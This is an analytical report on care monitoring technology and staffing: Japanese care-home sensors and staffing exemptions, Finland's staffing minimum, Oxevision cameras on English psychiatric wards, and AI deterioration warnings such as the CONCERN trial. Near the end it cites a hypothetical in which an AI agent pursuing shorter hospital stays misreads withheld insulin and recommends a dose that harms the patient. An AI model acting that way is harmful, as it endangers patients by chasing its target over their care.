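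Few homes have used monitoring to cut night staff. The ministry reported a survey of care providers in *介護現場の生産性向上等の推進* (2026), a paper for its advisory committee on care fees. Of 2,705 providers using monitoring devices, 40.4% had replaced fixed rounds with visits based on each resident's condition and 35.8% made rounds less often, but only 3.3% had reduced night staff. Most used the devices to assist staff, but one in five made no fixed rounds and visited residents individually, for example when a sensor went off. Those providers depend heavily on the sensors, whether or not they have cut staff.

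### Fewer staff overall

In the 2024 revision the ministry extended the night exemption to geriatric health facilities, which provide rehabilitation, and lowered their usual night minimum from 2 staff to 1.6. It also created a broader exemption for "designated facilities", mainly private homes with care included. These may employ 0.9 of a full-time worker for every three residents instead of the usual one. A private home with 60 residents would need 18 full-time staff instead of 20, and would have about 4.3 people on duty on average instead of 4.8.

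The average designated facility had one worker for every 2.6 residents in 2023, or 23 staff for 60 residents. A facility that went from that average to the new minimum would lose about 22% of its staff, much more than the 10% reduction in the rule.

The ministry set out the conditions in *特定施設等における人員配置基準の特例的な柔軟化等について* (2025), a briefing for the deregulation council. A home must install monitoring devices in every room, give all care workers headsets or similar devices, and use software for care records. It must ask residents about the monitoring beforehand and may switch it off for those who object. It must also divide up the work, for instance by hiring assistants for cleaning and meals.

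After a trial of at least three months, the home has to show with data that care workers spend a larger share of their time on direct care and that their total hours and overtime have fallen. Scores on questionnaires about residents' wellbeing and staff stress must not have worsened. The home then reports the same measures at least once a year.

These measures do not include falls, fractures or hospital admissions, although the home's committee must consider safety. The comparison also includes only residents surveyed both before and after the trial, and the home may leave out anyone whose decline had another cause. A woman who falls in the second month, breaks her hip and is still in hospital at the end would not be counted. As with the night rule, the home must meet the ordinary minimum throughout the trial, so the annual reports provide the first test of staffing below 3:1.

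Only nine homes, run by three companies, were using the exemption at the end of November 2025. By mid-January 2026 the ministry knew of 27, out of roughly 6,100 designated facilities. Among 479 facilities that had not applied, 39% said it was hard to use several technologies together, and 38% were not considering staffing at the level the exemption allows. Eight of the homes using the exemption had filed data on working conditions. They averaged 1.33 hours of overtime a month, against 4.69 at homes that received the ministry's productivity bonus. But these eight homes volunteered and came from an unusually well-equipped group, so their figures can't show what would happen elsewhere.

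### What the demonstration projects measured

The ministry tested the approach in ten homes in the fiscal year that began in April 2024. Three designated facilities were continuing work from the previous year, six were new, and the tenth was a special nursing home. The homes combined sensors, headsets and record software with the use of assistants. Staff logged their activities for five days at a time, and the ministry scaled the results to an eight-hour shift.

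Direct care rose in all three groups, and the ministry concluded that the six new homes had maintained or improved the quality of care. But the number of residents per worker rose too, in nine of the ten homes. Dividing the minutes of care by the number of residents gives a less impressive result:

| Homes | Residents per worker | Direct care per worker, minutes per shift | Direct care per resident, minutes |
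|---|---|---|---|
| Three continuing facilities | 2.8 → 3.0 | 209 → 232 | 75 → 78 |
| Six new facilities | 2.7 → 2.9 | 234 → 251 | 88 → 86 |
| One special nursing home | 2.7 → 3.0 | 258 → 277 | 95 → 92 |

The last column is a rough calculation from simple averages, and the first row is the roughest because its staffing and time figures start from different dates. Still, the column suggests that fewer workers gave each resident about as much care as before, though not more, which would be a real achievement in a country short of care workers.

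It is unclear how much of the change was due to the sensors. Assistants took over jobs such as serving meals and washing dishes, and the ministry left the assistants' non-care work out of the time figures. This would have raised the share of care workers' time spent on direct care even without new equipment. There was also no comparison group. At the special nursing home, some of the fall in staffing came from resignations and sick leave, and managers credited the equipment with helping them cope.

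Some workload results were encouraging. In the new facilities, the share of staff with low stress scores rose from 49% to 56%. Interviewees said that colleagues no longer checked the same room twice, and that night workers used the time saved on rounds to write rosters and records. At the three continuing facilities, however, slack time, when workers are free to respond to sudden needs, fell from 36.6 to 22.9 minutes per shift. Workers can answer alarms in this time, though managers may regard it as spare and staffing ratios do not count that work.

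The ministry did not list falls among the outcomes, and ten homes could hardly have shown a change in serious injuries. If they had 600 residents and 3% normally broke a hip each year, there would be four or five fractures in three months. If lower staffing raised the risk by a third, there would be one or two more, too few to distinguish from chance. The proportion of staff who saw an improvement in residents' facial expressions rose from 16% to 61%, but this is weak evidence because the staff knew about the new equipment.

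### What economists found in homes with robots

The economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka have done larger studies of Japanese homes. Their "robots" include monitoring devices as well as machines that help lift residents or help them walk. Well-managed homes might both buy robots and keep their staff, so *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* estimates the robots' effect by comparing staffing in areas with high and low robot subsidies. This method works if the subsidies affect staffing only by leading homes to buy robots.

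They found that robots increased employment and made it easier to keep staff. The added jobs were for care workers and nurses on flexible contracts. Monthly wages of regular nurses fell, which they considered consistent with a lighter burden of care, but which could also mean that nurses lost paid night shifts. The method may not isolate the effect of robots, because regions that subsidise them generously may also help care homes to recruit in other ways. Eggleston, Lee and colleagues (2026) again report better retention and more flexible jobs, and call for more research on workers and quality of care.

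The main evidence on how residents are affected comes from *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, by Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, which followed the same homes over time. Robot adoption was associated with higher employment and retention, most strongly for non-regular care workers and for monitoring robots. Workers moved towards tasks that need human touch, and homes used fewer physical restraints and had fewer pressure ulcers (sores caused by lying too long in one position). *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity, Revenue* (2024), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, gives some of the study's figures: 26% fewer pressure ulcers, 7% fewer falls at night and 3% fewer full-time care workers, even though total employment rose.

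Residents could plausibly get fewer pressure ulcers if workers have more time to turn them, or if the homes keep experienced staff who know which residents need turning. But Lee and colleagues also found more falls with mobility robots, perhaps because frail residents tried to move around more.

These results are good evidence that sensors can assist care workers without replacing them, but poor evidence for the staffing exemptions. The surveys took place in early 2020 and 2022, before the 2024 rule, and the homes that bought robots generally gained staff. A home that installs the same sensors and then cuts its staff by a tenth may not get the same reduction in pressure ulcers, since residents still need someone to turn them.

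### Finland's lower minimum

Finland has also lowered minimum staffing in care for older people, but without requiring technology. An earlier government had decided to raise the minimum in round-the-clock care gradually to 0.7 workers per resident. Its successor first kept the minimum at 0.65 and, according to the social affairs ministry's *Minimum staffing level in 24-hour care for older people to remain unchanged*, cut the funding of regional care authorities by €89 million a year to match. The minimum fell to 0.6 in January 2025, as the ministry states in *Services for older people*. A home with 60 residents now needs 36 workers, compared with 39 at the previous level and 42 at the planned one. Even allowing for differences in how the countries count staff, this is far above Japan's minimum of 20, or 18 with the exemption.

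In Finland, saving money was a more visible reason than technology for lowering the minimum. The summary of the Finnish Government's bill, *Regeringens proposition till riksdagen med förslag till lag om ändring av lagen* (2024), ties the change to the 2025 budget and does not mention technology. GOLTC, a research network on long-term care, notes that digital services have been a central aim of recent Finnish governments' policy on such care. But Japan's tests, despite their gaps, are better than Finland's approach, which lets a home reduce staff to 0.6 without installing a sensor, running a trial or measuring anything.

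The Finnish care workers' union SuPer wants the minimum raised to 0.7. In *Minimum staffing ratio for elder care services must be raised to 0.7*, SuPer's president, Päivi Inberg, says that some employers staff only to the legal minimum, although staffing should follow residents' needs. If she is right, lowering a minimum reduces staffing even in homes whose residents need more. When the minimum was 0.65, the Finnish ministry's answer was that a home must exceed it if its residents need more care.

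### Objections in Japan and the pressure to relax the tests

Japan's advisory committee on care fees raised similar concerns about how far employers would cut staffing. After members commented on the draft of the 2024 exemption, the ministry's redraft, *第233回介護給付費分科会でのご意見を踏まえた審議報告記載事項の見直し案*, held each home to the staffing level it files after its trial, so a home can't automatically drop to 0.9. To go lower later, it must run another trial. The committee also asked the ministry to check whether care remains safe and workloads remain manageable after the exemption begins, and to interview workers about whether managers had really taken their views into account.

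The ministry's broader reply is that productivity means a lighter workload and more time with residents. It reported that staff in the demonstration homes tended to become anxious or dissatisfied when the equipment arrived, but grew more positive with time. But its targets include loosening staffing in the three main types of home by 8.1% from the 2023 level by 2029, and by 33.2% by 2040. If the second figure means a third more residents per worker, each resident would have about a quarter less staff time. Technology would have to make up for that whole loss before anyone got more care. As in England's plan, the same saved time is meant both to cover for fewer staff and to give people more care.

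The deregulation council wants easier tests. In February 2026 it complained that staff must log 24 kinds of activity every ten minutes, and that requiring a larger share of direct care discourages homes from using machines that shorten it, such as care showers and beds that turn residents automatically. Both complaints are reasonable. A machine that safely halves the time needed to turn someone could make a home fail the test. But if the ministry drops the direct-care test without starting to measure falls and other injuries, it will know even less about what happens to residents when homes cut staff. The council wants the activity logs simplified in fiscal 2026 and a decision on the direct-care requirement by fiscal 2029.

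## Camera monitoring on English mental health wards

About half of England's mental health trusts, the NHS bodies that run psychiatric hospitals, have put cameras in patients' bedrooms. This goes further than Japanese care homes, which mostly use sensors to learn when a resident leaves bed. The trusts use Oxevision, a system from Oxehealth, which now trades as LIO. They told staff to keep making their usual checks on patients, but most of the expected savings from Oxevision came from having staff watch patients for fewer hours.

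Much of the evidence on camera monitoring comes from the Lampard Inquiry, a public inquiry into the deaths of mental health inpatients in Essex between 2000 and 2023. There were at least 2,000 such deaths, according to the BBC's *Grave concerns over patient safety system in mental health units*. The inquiry heard from the company, campaigners and several trusts, and commissioned two statisticians to review the research.

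### What the camera measures

Staff on mental health wards check higher-risk patients more often. Zephan Trent, a director of the trust that runs mental health services in Essex, described the trust's rules to the Lampard Inquiry (2025). At the lowest of four levels, staff must know where the patient is. At the second, they must check on the patient at least four times an hour, at unpredictable times. Patients at the highest risk may get one-to-one care, in which a worker watches them continuously.

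Oxevision puts an infrared-sensitive camera in the patient's bedroom. Each heartbeat slightly changes the light that skin reflects, and the chest moves with each breath, so software can estimate pulse and breathing rates from the video. Staff take a reading on a screen in the nurses' station or on a tablet, and see 15 seconds of video each time.

The software also tracks movement and, depending on the ward, can alert staff when a patient gets out of bed, lingers in the doorway or leaves the room, or when a second person comes in. In Essex it sounds an alert when someone has been in the bathroom for more than three minutes. The camera doesn't cover the bathroom, so the alert means only that the patient went in and has not come out. Under the trust's policy, a worker must then go to the room. They may call out to the patient, but must be satisfied that the patient is safe.

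The software measures pulse and breathing rate only when staff ask for a reading, and no alert sounds if either becomes dangerous. If a patient has secretly taken an overdose and is lying in bed breathing more and more slowly, the screen may show nothing unusual until somebody takes a reading. Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, the University of Oxford statisticians who reviewed 45 papers for the Lampard Inquiry (2026), found that the measurements could match those taken by staff if the patient kept still and enough skin was visible. Researchers had shown this only for a certain range of skin tones, and tattoos could interfere.

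NSUN, a network led by people who use mental health services, argues that patients who feel reassured by Oxevision often overestimate what it can do. It would be more dangerous for staff to overestimate it.

### A safety net between checks

Managers at North East London NHS Foundation Trust told staff that Oxevision was a "safety net" between required checks, according to the Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence*. Trent took the same position for Essex: "Observations should not be conducted remotely." Staff could take a pulse reading during a check, but they had to see the patient in person and engage with them. Used this way, Oxevision assists staff by adding warnings between the usual rounds.

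Such warnings are needed because a patient on 15-minute checks is out of sight for nearly all of each hour. In a survey of 43 staff on one acute ward, 79% felt that a patient could have an incident in their room without staff knowing.

An early study on a men's acute ward, however, aimed to find out whether nurses could safely make their checks remotely, from the nursing office. Economists who later modelled the savings suggested that patients might sleep better because staff could do night checks without entering the room. Better sleep is a good reason to want this, since opening a door four times an hour all night does patients little good. But the camera then replaces part of the check, and a worker looking at a tablet can't talk to a patient who is awake and frightened, and may not see what is under the blanket.

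### Where the savings were supposed to come from

In *Economic impact of a vision-based patient monitoring system*, Buckley, Malcolm and Hanlon (2024) made the fullest case that Oxevision pays for itself. They worked for the York Health Economics Consortium, and Oxehealth funded the project. They scaled results from before-and-after studies at five trusts to a 16-bed ward at 90% occupancy. The publisher, PLOS, retracted the article in July 2026, so these figures are not reliable estimates of savings, though they do show what the estimated savings depended on.

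| Per ward | Acute ward | Older adults' ward |
|---|---|---|
| Time per night check, seconds | 25.8 → 14.3 | 20.3 → 10.1 |
| One-to-one care per patient per day, hours | 2.38 → 1.79 | 2.61 → 1.21 |
| Cost of Oxevision per year | £29,457 | £29,472 |
| Net saving to the NHS per year, including staff time | £93,433 | £413,651 |
| Net saving in cash per year | £46,437 | £77,628 |

The one-to-one hours are averages over all patients, most of whom have no one-to-one care on a given day.

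Shorter night checks save staff little time. Buckley and colleagues assumed that 90% of patients on an acute ward needed night checks, a fifth of them every 15 minutes and the rest every hour, which makes about 21 checks an hour for the whole ward. Saving 11.5 seconds on each check frees about four minutes of staff time an hour, spread over intervals too short to replace a member of staff.

The reduction in one-to-one care is much larger, at about 8.5 hours of staff time a day on the acute ward and 20 hours on the older adults' ward. This time is also easier to turn into cash savings, because wards often book temporary staff for one-to-one care and can book fewer. On the acute ward, this reduction accounts for 84% of the savings before the cost of the system. The other benefits are worth about £20,000 a year, so without the reduction the ward would lose more than £9,000.

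The acute ward would still recover the system's cost in cash if its temporary staff did only about 10% less one-to-one care, rather than the 26% less in the model. A trust could reasonably find that attractive even if it distrusted the headline figure. But the economists did not list the time staff spend answering alerts among the costs, and that time could offset some of the saving.

Counsel for INQUEST, a charity that works on deaths in state care, told the statisticians that witnesses had repeatedly said Oxevision should not replace one-to-one observation. A ward could follow that rule and still save staff hours. If early warnings prevent self-harm, for example, fewer patients may become ill or distressed enough to need one-to-one care. But a ward could also save hours by replacing some observation, ending one-to-one care sooner because a camera is monitoring the patient. The accounts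 would show the same saving either way, although the risks to patients would be quite different. Christodoulou said that ward practice would explain any reduction, and that this was outside the statisticians' expertise. Trusts cannot tell from the economic papers which kind of saving they would get.

### Why the savings figures failed

A before-and-after study cannot separate the camera's effect from that of other changes made at the same time. In one study of two dementia wards in Coventry and Warwickshire, hours of enhanced observation fell by 71% after Oxevision was introduced. A policy on observations also changed during the study, and the researchers chose not to analyse the figure further. Buckley and colleagues appear to have used the same result in their model. Their figure for older adults' wards, a 70.9% reduction in one-to-one care by permanent staff, came from two wards in one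 trust. They valued this reduction at £140,335 a year, about a third of the net saving on such a ward.

Observations can fall substantially without Oxevision. *Reducing and Improving Patient Observations in a London Psychiatric Ward* (Diaz, Sesay and Coltman, 2026) describes an acute ward that halved its high-level observations over 18 months, from 18 a week to 9. The team included all staff in decisions about observation, assessed new patients' risk instead of observing them intensively by default, and improved communication with patients. None of these changes involved a camera. Violence did not increase, and spending on temporary staff fell to zero in September 2025. This was a before-and-after study on a single ward, so it doesn't prove that the changes caused the drop. If a ward had installed cameras during the same period, a similar drop might well have been attributed to them.

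The estimates were also very imprecise. In an earlier model of an acute ward, economists from the same consortium assumed a 20% reduction in one-to-one hours. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from a 36% reduction to a 13% increase. When they left one-to-one care out of the model, the saving disappeared. In their model of psychiatric intensive care units, they assumed a 7% reduction, but the data were also compatible with a 41% increase. Leaving one-to-one care out of this model cut the annual saving from £72,000 a ward to £1,140.

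PLOS's notice of 15 July, *Retraction* (2026), gives further reasons for doubt. Oxehealth had analysed the data from all five trusts, and the economists told PLOS that they had not had access to the full clinical data. Oxehealth had also taken part in the decision to publish. PLOS's reviewers found that the economists had not adequately justified some of their assumptions and might have chosen inputs in a biased way. The economists agreed to the retraction. The article also gives two different figures for the acute ward's net cash saving, £46,437 in the results and £68,854 in the discussion.

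Eight days later, Donnelly told the inquiry that the economic studies suggested there could be savings but were "not convincing evidence". Donnelly read out a line from one of the papers, which called the system "likely to be cost saving", and explained that the statistics did not support that wording. *Mental health services in Essex*, Edwards's summary of that day's hearing, wrongly reports that the experts confirmed savings were most likely.

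### Whether patients were safer

The best-known safety result is a 44% reduction in self-harm in bedrooms, from a study that compared two wards with Oxevision, again in Coventry and Warwickshire, with control wards without it. Self-harm fell by 22% on the Oxevision wards, a change small enough to be due to chance. It rose on the control wards, by roughly 40% if one works back from the published figures, and the researchers did not explain why. The 44% is how much lower self-harm was on the Oxevision wards than it would have been if it had risen there as it did on the control wards.

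Buckley and colleagues' model treats the 44% as if it were the fall in self-harm that a ward would see. On their acute ward, that would cut incidents from about 49 a year to 27, whereas a 22% fall would leave about 39.

Comparing the Oxevision wards with control wards is sound in principle, but there were so few control wards that one or two very ill patients could have caused the rise in self-harm on them. A rise across dozens of control wards would be good reason to think that self-harm would have risen on the Oxevision wards too without the cameras, which would make the 22% fall more impressive. The trust also chose which wards got the cameras, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

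The other results have similar weaknesses. The dementia study found fewer falls at night and fewer emergency department visits, but had no control wards. A study of an intensive care unit with cameras in 12 bedrooms found fewer assaults overall, but the decrease in those bedrooms was not statistically significant. Company employees worked on both this study and the one on self-harm. That is common in medical research, as Donnelly pointed out, but drug trials usually have safeguards, such as an analysis plan fixed in advance or an analyst who doesn't know which group had the treatment.

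A later study pooled incident reports from six trusts and reported a "promising association" between Oxevision and fewer incidents. A journal had retracted an earlier version because its researchers had not declared in the right section that some of them worked for Oxehealth. Pooling reduces the role of chance, but it cannot remove a bias that the original studies share. If trusts tend to install cameras after an unusually bad year, incidents will tend to fall the next year in all of them, even if the cameras have no effect.

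Griffiths, Saunders and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 studies of surveillance on mental health wards in *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives*. Nine of the studies were about camera systems like Oxevision, and the rest were about closed-circuit television, body-worn cameras and other devices. They rated half of the studies as low quality, and nine had a declared conflict of interest. They judged the studies too different to pool and found insufficient evidence that surveillance made wards safer or cheaper.

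Donnelly and Christodoulou were slightly more favourable. They found "low to moderate support" for the idea that camera monitoring may improve some safety outcomes, with substantial uncertainty about the size of the effect and whether the cameras cause it. The company maintains that Oxevision has played a critical role in preventing harm. That may be true in particular cases, since answering an alert can save a patient's life. But overall safety also depends on how often staff miss something because they trusted the camera, which hardly any of the research measured.

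### When staff trust the camera too much

A three-minute limit for the bathroom is short because bathrooms are a known danger on these wards, but it also produces many false alarms. If each patient on a 14-patient ward spent more than three minutes in the bathroom four times a day, staff would get 56 alerts a day, or about one every 26 minutes. Nearly all would be for people washing or using the toilet. At two minutes each, answering them would take almost two hours a day.

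After weeks of this, a worker who is busy with someone else may clear an alert without going to look, or assume that a colleague has gone. If the software then raises no alert, the worker may assume that nothing is wrong. This is automation complacency, which researchers have also produced in experiments with clinicians. Short-staffed wards are especially prone to it because the same staff have to answer every alert and carry out the scheduled checks.

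The law firm Bindmans, which represents bereaved families, warned the inquiry's chair that staff might delegate the monitoring of patients to the "digital eye", according to Democracy for Sale's *Is it safe?*. The same article quotes a trust that dismissed three people after a patient's death in March 2023. The trust said it had never meant technology to replace the responsibilities of staff. A policy like that depends on somebody noticing when staff stop following it. The studies of Oxevision mostly measured incidents and staff hours, so few of them could have detected a decline in the number or quality of visits to patients.

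In-person checks fail too. Edwards reports that the inquiry's counsel, at the end of the July hearings, described failures in observation and falsified clinical records, among other problems. Oxevision could help, because Essex staff record their checks on its tablets as they make them, and video can show investigators whether anyone entered a room. But this helps patients only if managers look at the records before something goes wrong.

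Consent rules also affect safety. North East London at first did not require patients' consent, but by October 2023 its rules kept bedroom cameras off unless the patient agreed or staff had identified a risk. Oxford Health NHS Foundation Trust also asks patients to opt in, although clinicians may override a patient who lacks capacity to decide. These rules protect patients' privacy better and may spare some people the distress or paranoia that monitoring can worsen. But they leave cameras on in some rooms and off in others, and a worker who loses track may rely on alerts from a room where the camera is off.

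Refusals also reduce the savings. If the licence fee stayed the same and 40% of patients on the acute ward refused, the annual cash saving in the retracted model would fall from about £46,000 to £16,000, and if 61% refused there would be no saving. A trust that had budgeted for the full amount would have a financial reason to discourage patients from refusing.

### What the trusts decided

The trusts that gave evidence to the inquiry made very different decisions. North East London had installed Oxevision throughout many of its wards by mid-2024, and in 2025 it considered a new four-year contract. Its reviewers recommended ending the system's use in all bedrooms. They found not enough evidence that it achieved its aims, little evidence that patients had given informed and voluntary consent, and significant safety concerns. The trust has since removed it from most wards, but keeps it in seclusion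 rooms, where staff isolate patients who may harm others, and in the suites where police bring people for assessment.

Oxford Health began using Oxevision in six rooms in 2017. It twice suspended testing during the pilot, once over concerns about governance and security, and in its own report it asked the supplier to be more open. It still expanded the system in 2022 and again from 2024. Adding an eating disorder ward, due in June 2026, would bring coverage to 25 of its 26 mental health wards. Feedback from staff and patients was generally positive, but the trust had lost access to some of its clinical systems, which limited what it could measure.

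East London NHS Foundation Trust uses Oxevision only in seclusion rooms, on 13 wards. The case for it is stronger there because patients in seclusion may be too distressed or violent for anyone to take their pulse safely, and a camera can provide a reading staff would otherwise lack. Even so, the trust's director of nursing told the inquiry of an "ongoing need to guard against substitution for in-person observation".

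North East London's decision is easier to defend for ordinary bedrooms, based on current evidence. At the rates in the retracted model, the cost of Oxevision would pay for about 2.4 hours of temporary staff time per ward each day. No study has compared the cameras with spending the same money on staff, who could talk to patients as well as watch them.

Fiona Scolding, the company's barrister, suggested that randomised trials are difficult in mental health because there are fewer beds than in general hospitals and because it would be unethical to withhold a treatment known to work. Donnelly accepted that there would be difficulties, particularly over consent, but the ethical objection applies only once there is compelling evidence of benefit. Buckley and colleagues had themselves recommended a trial that randomised whole wards or hospitals. Trusts could have run one while installing the system.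 North East London added cameras to three wards in March 2023, two more that October and eight in the first half of 2024. If it had drawn lots for the order, the wards still waiting would have been a fair comparison group, and every ward would still have got cameras.

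## AI that warns when a hospital patient is getting worse

Early-warning systems on general hospital wards automatically keep recalculating each patient's risk from the electronic record, unlike Oxevision, which measures a patient's pulse only on request. Hospitals hope these systems will reduce failure to rescue, because signs that a patient is getting worse often appear hours before anyone acts on them.

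The best evidence that such a system can save lives comes from a randomised trial of CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses). Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) reported in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* that it lowered the risk of death in hospital by 36%. Nature Medicine published the trial in April 2025. But CONCERN's scores depend on how often nurses check their patients, so it may work less well where nurses are scarce.

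### From the record to treatment

The simplest systems add up points for abnormal vital signs, such as a fast pulse or low blood pressure, and alert staff when the total passes a fixed limit. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) is a widely used example. Machine-learning systems instead estimate risk using a model that developers fit to the records of earlier patients, marked to show who got worse. The hospital runs the model on its current patients and chooses the score at which staff get an alert.

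Brad Goettl, a senior nurse at the American Nurses Enterprise, describes a patient whose heart rate rises over six hours from 87 to 92, then 107, then 125 (Hagland, 2026, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*). A simple alarm might sound only at 125. A model could combine the earlier rise with a borderline fever and an old wound infection, none of which would worry a busy nurse by itself.

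An alert helps the patient only if someone notices it, examines the patient and reaches a doctor, and the doctor starts the right treatment in time. If staff complete each step for 80% of the patients who reach it, only 41% of patients get through all four. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a review of randomised trials, cautions that the benefit may depend on this whole sequence, not just on the algorithm's accuracy.

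Accurate alerts have failed for this reason before. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, another review, describes a 2013 trial by Bailey and colleagues with 19,116 patients at one American hospital. The alerts were highly specific for death and transfer to intensive care. But flagged patients whose alerts went to the nurse manager in real time were no less likely to die or need intensive care than flagged patients in the control group.

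At Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, nurses working remotely screened alerts from the Advance Alert Monitor before ward staff had to deal with them. Escobar and colleagues evaluated the system in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2020, and Rossetti and colleagues cite that evaluation among those in which early-warning systems improved outcomes. But the hospitals gained a team of nurses as well as an algorithm, so the results are not evidence for installing the software alone.

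### How CONCERN detects a nurse's worry

CONCERN looks for behaviour like that of the nurse who suspected a leak after bowel surgery and took an extra set of measurements before she had any proof. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) lists the model's inputs, which include how often nurses record each vital sign, add an optional comment, give an as-needed medicine or withhold a scheduled one. The model counts entries made at unusual times separately, and also uses 21 topics from nurses' notes, such as "general concern".

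The model uses the number of vital sign entries rather than their values. A breathing rate taken in the middle of the night, when staff try to let patients sleep, suggests that staff are concerned even if the result is normal. An earlier study, summarised in Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, found that patients who died had 6 to 10 more vital signs recorded within 48 hours than patients who survived.

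Every hour, CONCERN gives each patient a green, yellow or red icon showing their risk of deterioration in the next 24 hours. The icon appears on the patient list that nurses and doctors see when they log in, and does not interrupt their work. The 2021 paper points out that "the nurse is already aware that the patient is at risk". CONCERN mainly helps by showing the nurse's worry to doctors, who may otherwise wait for a vital sign to become abnormal. It assists nurses and would be hard to use as a replacement for them, because it has little data unless they keep checking patients.

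CONCERN's developers often say that it predicts deterioration 42 hours earlier than other systems. The figure comes from a comparison in which a red CONCERN score was about as strong a sign of an event 48 hours later as a high NEWS score was of an event six hours later. This does not mean that staff get 42 extra hours to prepare for each emergency.

### The CONCERN trial

Rossetti and colleagues ran the trial in four hospitals in two health systems in the north-eastern United States. They randomly assigned 74 units (53 ordinary wards and 21 intensive care units), 37 to display the icon and 37 not to. Each health system took part for a year between October 2020 and October 2022. All units kept the same rules for calling for help.

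The trial included 60,893 hospital stays by adults. It excluded patients in palliative care and those with orders not to resuscitate.

| Outcome | CONCERN | Usual care | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 | |
| Deaths | 181 | 265 | 35.6% lower risk |
| Average stay, hours | 157.9 | 172.7 | 8.6% shorter |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower risk |
| Unexpected transfers to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 24.9% higher risk |

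Before adjustment, there were 5.5 deaths per 1,000 stays with CONCERN and 9.5 without it. After adjustment, the confidence interval for the reduction in risk of death was 22% to 47%. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly. The researchers reported an 11.2% reduction in length of stay, but their adjusted ratio of 0.914 and the average stays both correspond to 8.6%, or about 15 hours.

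The rise in transfers is probably part of how CONCERN helped, since patients who reach intensive care sooner can get treatment sooner. But it also makes the death count harder to interpret, because the analysis counted only each patient's first event. If a patient moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there a week later, the analysis counted the transfer but not the death. The rise in transfers could therefore have removed some deaths from the count.

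This is unlikely to explain the whole result. Applying the adjusted effects to the usual-care rates gives about 3.4 fewer deaths and 3.4 more transfers per 1,000 stays, so it could do so only if nearly every additional patient transferred had died. The lower rate of sepsis would bias the count in the other direction. In a later analysis of 1,013 stays with unexpected transfers, listed by Columbia University, patients from CONCERN wards were less likely to die than those from usual-care wards. This is reassuring, but transferring less seriously ill patients would also lower the death rate among those transferred.

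The trial also excluded patients who got a do-not-resuscitate order before any trial event, which could be a second source of bias. If a red icon prompted doctors to discuss these orders sooner, more of the patients likely to die would have been excluded from the CONCERN group. Counting every death in hospital under the unit that first admitted the patient would avoid both problems.

The trial is still much stronger evidence than the before-and-after studies behind Oxevision. An icon is unlikely to prevent a third of deaths everywhere, but because the trial was randomised, differences between wards are unlikely to explain the benefit. Other hospitals need to repeat the trial, preferably with researchers who have no stake in the system. Rossetti discloses being a named inventor on a related patent application in *Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI* (2026).

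Columbia's current study of CONCERN in five health systems is observational, so it can't provide that confirmation. A separate trial may help to show whether AI warnings work more generally. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for this trial, which would introduce a different system in Korean hospitals in stages.

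### If nurses are fewer or software writes the notes

The CONCERN trial did not compare staffing levels or test software that writes notes, so any claim about how either would affect the signal is an inference.

Suppose nurses on a well-staffed ward measure a patient's vital signs three times in a twelve-hour shift if the patient is stable, and seven times if they are worried. On a short-staffed ward, they might manage only two measurements for a stable patient and three for one they are worried about. A model trained on the well-staffed ward could then rate the second patient as low risk, because three measurements were normal for stable patients there. Retraining the model on the short-staffed ward's records could help it detect the smaller difference between two and three, but more of that difference would be due to chance. Retraining also couldn't help if a nurse never reached the bedside,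 because her concern wouldn't show in the records.

Redfern, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) write in *The association between nurse staffing levels and the timeliness of vital signs* that nurses widely report missing or delaying care when they are short-staffed. Even when nurses do the checks, they may enter the measurements into the computer much later on a hectic shift, says Kelly Gleason, a nurse researcher who was not involved in the trial, in CODEX Learning Hub's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*. An hourly score can't use the measurements until they are entered.

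Poor staffing was widespread during the trial by Rossetti and colleagues, and CONCERN still worked. This suggests that the signal remains useful during ordinary shortages. It is weaker evidence about a hospital that deliberately cuts nursing posts because it has CONCERN. Fewer checks there could turn more icons green, and managers might take this as a sign that patients were safe with fewer nurses.

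Automatic recording could weaken the signal even if the number of nurses stayed the same. If a monitor sends a patient's pulse to the record every five minutes, the number of entries no longer depends on how worried a nurse is. CONCERN's developers anticipated this in 2021, but they expected nurses to add more comments to the automatic data and planned to adapt the model.

*The Golden Rule for AI Model Inputs of Nurse-Generated Data* (Rossetti, Lee and colleagues, 2026) advises developers that a nurse who takes the time to record something optional probably has a very good reason. An ambient scribe that turned every remark into a note would remove the effort that makes an optional note informative. Companies already sell such tools. *Ambience Healthcare Unveils AI-Native Inpatient Nursing Suite to Reduce Cognitive Burden* (Pennic, 2026) reported the launch of software that fills in nurses'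 charts from the speech it picks up.

These tools could also improve the signal. A scribe that records measurements as the nurse says them would reduce late charting, and the nurse's words might be a clearer sign of worry than the number of entries. But a hospital that installs one would need to test CONCERN again, because the same entry would no longer mean the same thing.

The closest experiment tested summaries, not risk scores. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) describes adding either AI-written chart summaries or copied human text of the same length to patients' records, then having language models summarise the hospital stay. The models' summaries were less accurate with the AI-written text, by up to about half a point on a five-point scale. There was no such effect when AI only reworded the human notes, so the harm came from the content of the AI's notes, not their style.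 The effect was modest, but it shows that AI-written notes can make a record less useful to programs that later use it.

Gaps in records can mislead software too. Rossetti's 2026 presentation describes a hypothetical patient whose meal is late, so the nurse sensibly withholds insulin and gives crackers. An AI agent told to shorten hospital stays mistakes the deliberately withheld dose for a failure to follow the insulin protocol and recommends it to a junior doctor. The doctor gives the insulin, and the patient's blood sugar falls dangerously low.

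### Epic's sepsis model

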